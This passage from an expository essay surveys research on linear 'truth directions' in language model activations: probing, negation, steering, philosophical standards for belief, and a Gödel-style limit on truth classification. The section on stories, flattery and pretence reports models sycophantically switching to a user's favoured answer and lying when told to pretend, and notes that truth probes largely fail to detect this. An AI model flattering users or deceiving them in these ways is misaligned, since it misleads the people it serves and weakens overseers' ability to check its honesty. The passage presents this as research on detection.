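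In the last row, the training statements come without their opposites. When every statement has the form "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", the number words alone determine whether it is true, and a classifier that sees only the wording reaches 0.99 on new statements of this form. The same cue gives the wrong answer every time when "smaller" replaces "larger". The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model made nearly the same mistake, and the one on the larger model did little better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark had plotted the larger model's activations and seen both kinds of statement separate along a common direction, but a probe trained on only one kind may not pick up a direction that is visible in a plot.

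They also checked whether the direction only reflects how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. For negated translations, truth and text probability had a correlation of -0.89, so a probe that tracked probability would do worse than chance. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did do worse than chance. The truth probes in the second row of the table reached 0.96 and 0.99.

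Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations at the end of a statement and measured how this changed the model's true-or-false label. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labels real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, with and without "not", scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, found a direction that classified the test statements about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A direction's accuracy as a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

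The researchers were puzzled that the difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it classified truth badly. The direction (4, 2) in our example suggests a possible explanation, since it also contains a part that the later layers use. So these interventions show that something at the end of a statement influences the label, but they are weaker evidence that truth alone does so.

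### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that marking statements as true or false helps a network predict text, which is what pretraining rewards, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. If a writer claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a network that marks the claim as false can assign a higher probability to the writer later calling the earth flat.

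Their evidence from real text is thin. Annotators had marked events in 2,913 news articles as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance predicts. But an article can correctly report that an event did not happen, so this result does not show that false statements cluster together.

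The argument works better in a toy world. Each training example names two subjects with an attribute for each, such as a country and its capital. Either both attributes are right or both are random. If half the examples are right, a network that ignores the first pair does best to give the right second attribute a probability of about 0.5. A network that checks the first pair can be almost certain when the pair is right and spread its bets when it is wrong. With very many possible attributes, the average saving in log loss is

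-ρ log ρ - (1 - ρ) log(1 - ρ),

where ρ is the share of examples that are right. This comes to 0.69 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.056 when ρ is 0.99.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such examples. With ρ at 0.99, it memorised each subject's usual attribute within 1,000 batches. A linear probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident about the second attribute when the first was wrong.

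In a simple numerical example of this mechanism, the words "The capital of Poland is" add 1 to a component for Warsaw and subtract 1 from a component for Poland. The word "Warsaw" does the opposite, so the two cancel. If the text has "Lima" instead, that word adds 1 to a component for Peru and subtracts 1 from a component for Lima. Nothing cancels, and the four nonzero components form a vector of length √4 = 2.

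Suppose the activations also contain a component of length 1 that is the same for every statement. The total length is then 1 for the true statement and √(1 + 4) = 2.24 for the false one. The network next divides all its activations by this length, a step called normalization that most language models use. The shared component stays at 1 for the true statement and falls to 0.45 for the false one, so a probe can separate them with a threshold of 0.7. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false statements in their simplified network.

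They do not claim that large models work the same way, but they tested two of the theory's predictions on Llama-3-8B. The probability of the right completion of a statement was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise this probability, even after a misleading context.

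In the toy world, though, the "right" attribute is the one that the training data most often pair with a subject. If most examples had paired Australia with Sydney, the same mechanism would have put Sydney on the true side. The theory explains how a network could learn to mark whether a statement agrees with what texts usually assert, which matches truth only to the extent that the texts are accurate.

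### Unfamiliar wording, other layers, harder questions

If the mark depends on comparing a statement with something the network recalls, it should weaken when odd wording makes recall harder. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the mark does weaken. They added typos to true and false statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered them like the speech of Yoda, the Star Wars character who puts the end of a sentence first. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average log loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

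Haller and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. In all four model families tested, the AUC fell as perplexity rose. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the decline. The AUC also fell for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

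They conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. Some of the decline may have a simpler cause, since a network that fails to recognise a misspelt "Hanoi" cannot check what the sentence says about the city. Either way, whether the network marks a statement correctly depends on the statement's wording as well as its meaning.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the answer also depends on which layer of the model is probed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. On statements with "not", its AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means it almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers it did well on both kinds.

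Our example reproduces both stages. With activations such as (2, 1), where the link between city and country outweighs truth, the probe trained on plain statements gets the negated ones backwards. If a later layer shrinks the first number to 1 or -1 and doubles the second, the same method gives the direction (2, 4), and "Paris is not in Peru", now at (-1, 2), scores 6 instead of -6. Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses with negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the two dimensions were about equally strong at the layer Bürger's team had studied, but that the reversing one dominated in earlier layers and faded in later ones. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe a stage of processing.

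Harder statements separated into true and false only in much later layers. These included equations such as "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48" and claims about how many cities in a list of five lie in Germany. Probes also transferred less well between tasks as statements took more steps to check. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction that separated true from false, and sometimes made a probe work better on other factual statements.

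### Stories, flattery and pretence

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds of truth worked well on the others. But the probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55.

The probes did poorly on sycophancy, for example. The model answered a question about science or mathematics, then received it again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. Later training was partly responsible for the probes' failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers before a model was trained to act as an assistant, but afterwards only 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter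 model and 0.59 for one with 8 billion.

For the other kind of lying, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as the lie, because the user expected a false one. With the labels reversed, a probe for truth should have scored close to 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations close to 1. A result near 0.5 fits neither prediction and suggests that the instruction to pretend made true and false statements much harder to tell apart along the usual direction.

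A probe trained on all the data did well on every part of it. Ying and colleagues infer that some directions cover all cases, some cover a single kind, and others fall in between. To support this, they removed the general directions from the activations. A probe could still learn to separate true from false within one kind of statement, but it did little better than chance on the rest.

However, the general direction has to give a true statement a high score in ordinary text and a low one after the instruction to pretend, so it cannot be tracking whether the statement is true. It would be better described as tracking something like honesty. It may also combine separate features. If one activation separates true facts from false ones and another separates honest answers from flattering ones, a probe that adds the two may do well on both tasks, although no single quantity in the network makes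 both distinctions. Steering experiments also suggest this. Shifting activations along the direction for one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse.

### What the direction stands for

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann raised an objection that goes beyond the problem with negation. On the simple statements researchers use, truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify. A probe that fits the labels could be detecting any of these properties. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments cannot rule this out. Researchers can tell which property a probe detects only by testing it on statements where the properties differ.

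| What the direction might track | Where it comes apart from truth | What the experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Probable text | "Paris is not in France" is probable and false | The best probes classify negated statements correctly |
| Words that belong together | The same statement | This fits the early layers but not the middle ones |
| What accepted texts assert | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | Probes trained on facts also work on fiction |
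| What most people believe | Popular misconceptions | Probes do better than chance, but the test is weak |

Of the candidates for what the direction tracks, plausibility in the sense of probable text has the most evidence against it. What people assert is harder to rule out. The direction that separates true from false statements about the world also separates statements about Frodo that match the novel from ones that don't, even though Frodo is fictional and never carried anything. One can reply that everyone understands a sentence about Frodo as a claim about the story, and that as such it can be true. But a direction that tracked agreement with authoritative texts would separate these statements in the same way, and so would the direction in the one-layer model.

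Misconceptions could help to show whether a probe detects what is true or what people believe. Haller and colleagues tested probes on datasets including TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that many people get wrong. Before any rewording, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.75 on every dataset. But they were trained with the correct labels for other misconceptions, and many texts correct popular errors, so the probes may have learned to detect what careful writers assert.

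A better test needs truths that nobody has written down, which arithmetic can provide. Few texts are likely to contain "(37 + 15)/(12 - 8) = 13", so a network that separates this equation from wrong ones is probably not relying on how often people assert it. Poulis and colleagues found such a separation in the later layers, but it resembled the separation for facts much less than it would if the network had a single mark of truth. A network could have several marks, one for agreement with remembered text and another for agreement with its own calculation.

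If a model's training history determines what its internal directions represent, pretraining favours the first of these readings for facts. Training with rewards for checkable answers could change that, but none of these experiments compared directions before and after such training to test this.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state belief-like. Roughly, a state is accurate if it usually marks statements correctly when they concern things the model has had a chance to learn. It is coherent if the way it marks statements is consistent, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true. It is uniform if the same state marks truth across different subjects, and it meets the standard of use if it affects what the model outputs. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

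| Standard | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 on translations after training on numbers | Weaker with typos and unusual word order |
| Coherence | Middle layers handle statements with and without "not" | Early layers get negated statements backwards |
| Uniformity | Transfer between subjects and five kinds of truth | Failure on sycophancy and pretence, weak links to arithmetic |
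| Use | Shifting activations changes labels and completions | The most general direction slightly worsens answers |

We need all of these standards together. A state that marked every true statement as false and every false statement as true would still be coherent, because it would give a statement and its negation opposite labels. A quantity that researchers can compute from the activations could be accurate even if the network doesn't use it.

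The evidence is strongest for short, familiar statements of fact in the middle layers of fairly large models. There, the state is accurate, handles negation and affects the output, so it seems fair to call it belief-like to a considerable degree. Uniformity is the weakest point. The proposal also requires a single direction in a single model to meet all four standards. Nobody has shown this yet, and the favourable results come from several models and from probes fitted in several ways.

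A state that met all of these conditions would be a good candidate for representing what the model treats as true. The objection about common belief would still apply wherever researchers take the labels from what people already accept. Whether the state's content is truth or general acceptance would depend on one's theory of content.

### From one direction to a list of beliefs

Researchers can use a truth direction to classify only the statements they think to test. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious approach called "thought logging", which would produce a running list of an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as what it believes, wants or supposes. He argues that we need to know these attitudes to understand the system. In his example, the log of a chess program with the goal of winning would record a judgment,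 with confidence 0.8, that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Such a log must record both a proposition and the attitude taken to it, because the same sentence can express a belief, a supposition made for the sake of argument or a line spoken by a character. The difference matters in practice because truth probes fail when a model is told to pretend. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from lasting ones, which it would hold in its weights. A truth direction in activation space can therefore reveal at most an active judgment.

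Ordinary probing falls well short of a log, because researchers need a new probe for each proposition and so never discover a proposition they did not expect. With a truth direction, one probe covers many statements, but someone still has to supply the statements. Chalmers sees some progress in 2024 work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. They trained one probe to recognise names and another to recognise countries, then used a third to find which name the network had linked with which country. After the network processed a short text about several people, the three probes together could show that it represented Greg as living in Italy. The method works only for the types of name and relation that the researchers have prepared.

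Chalmers wants to judge such methods by the same two conditions, information and use, that many theories of content apply. To avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, he lets the log include simpler states, such as a thermostat's representation of the temperature, as "generalized" attitudes. He expects the programme to take decades and mentions that the halting problem, a limit on what algorithms can determine, may restrict it.

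### A limit from arithmetic

The same limit applies to marking statements as true. No fixed network, however large or well trained, can correctly classify every sentence about whole numbers that we can build from addition, multiplication, equality, "not", "and", "for every number" and "there is a number".

A network with fixed parameters and a limit on its running time performs only steps that a person could repeat with enough paper. Its verdicts are therefore computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure can produce each one in a finite time. This remains true if we add a probe or choose tokens at random, since a program could work through every possible choice and take the most probable verdict. The remaining step is to show that no computable procedure gets every sentence right, using an argument that goes back to Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

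1. Describe a program's run by a number. A run is a finite list of steps, and Gödel showed how to code such lists as single numbers, using only addition and multiplication to check them. For any program P, we can thus write an arithmetical sentence H(P) that is true exactly when P eventually halts after receiving its own text as input. It says that there is a number coding a complete run of this kind.
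2. Suppose that a network N classifies every arithmetical sentence correctly. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P, constructs H(P) and runs N on it. If N's verdict is "true", D goes into an endless loop. Otherwise D halts.
3. Give D its own text. If N's verdict on H(D) is "true", D never halts, so H(D) is false. If N's verdict is "false", D halts, so H(D) is true.

N misclassifies H(D) whichever answer it gives, so it does not classify every sentence correctly. A network that gives no answer avoids this error, but D then halts, so H(D) is true and the network has left it unmarked.

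Alfred Tarski proved the stronger result that, if every arithmetical sentence is given a code number, no arithmetical formula holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences. If such a formula existed, we could use it to construct a sentence, with code k, equivalent to the claim that the sentence with code k is not true. That sentence would be true exactly if it were not true, which is a contradiction. Since arithmetic can express every computable procedure, the theorem also implies that no program sorts the true arithmetical sentences from the false ones.

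Neither theorem rules out a program that classifies a given truth correctly. For example, if one program always prints "true" and another always prints "false", one of them is right about the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, even if nobody can prove which. Similarly, a table can store the correct labels for any finite list of sentences. The network N that we used to build D fails on the sentence H(D), but a different network may classify H(D) correctly and fail on a sentence built from it in the same way.

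Procedures also exist for deciding the truth of every sentence in some infinite families. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger described one for arithmetic sentences that use addition but not multiplication. Equations between particular numbers, such as those Poulis and colleagues used, need only calculation, so a network that gets them wrong does so for some other reason. A table with a single entry can mark "Paris is in France" as true.
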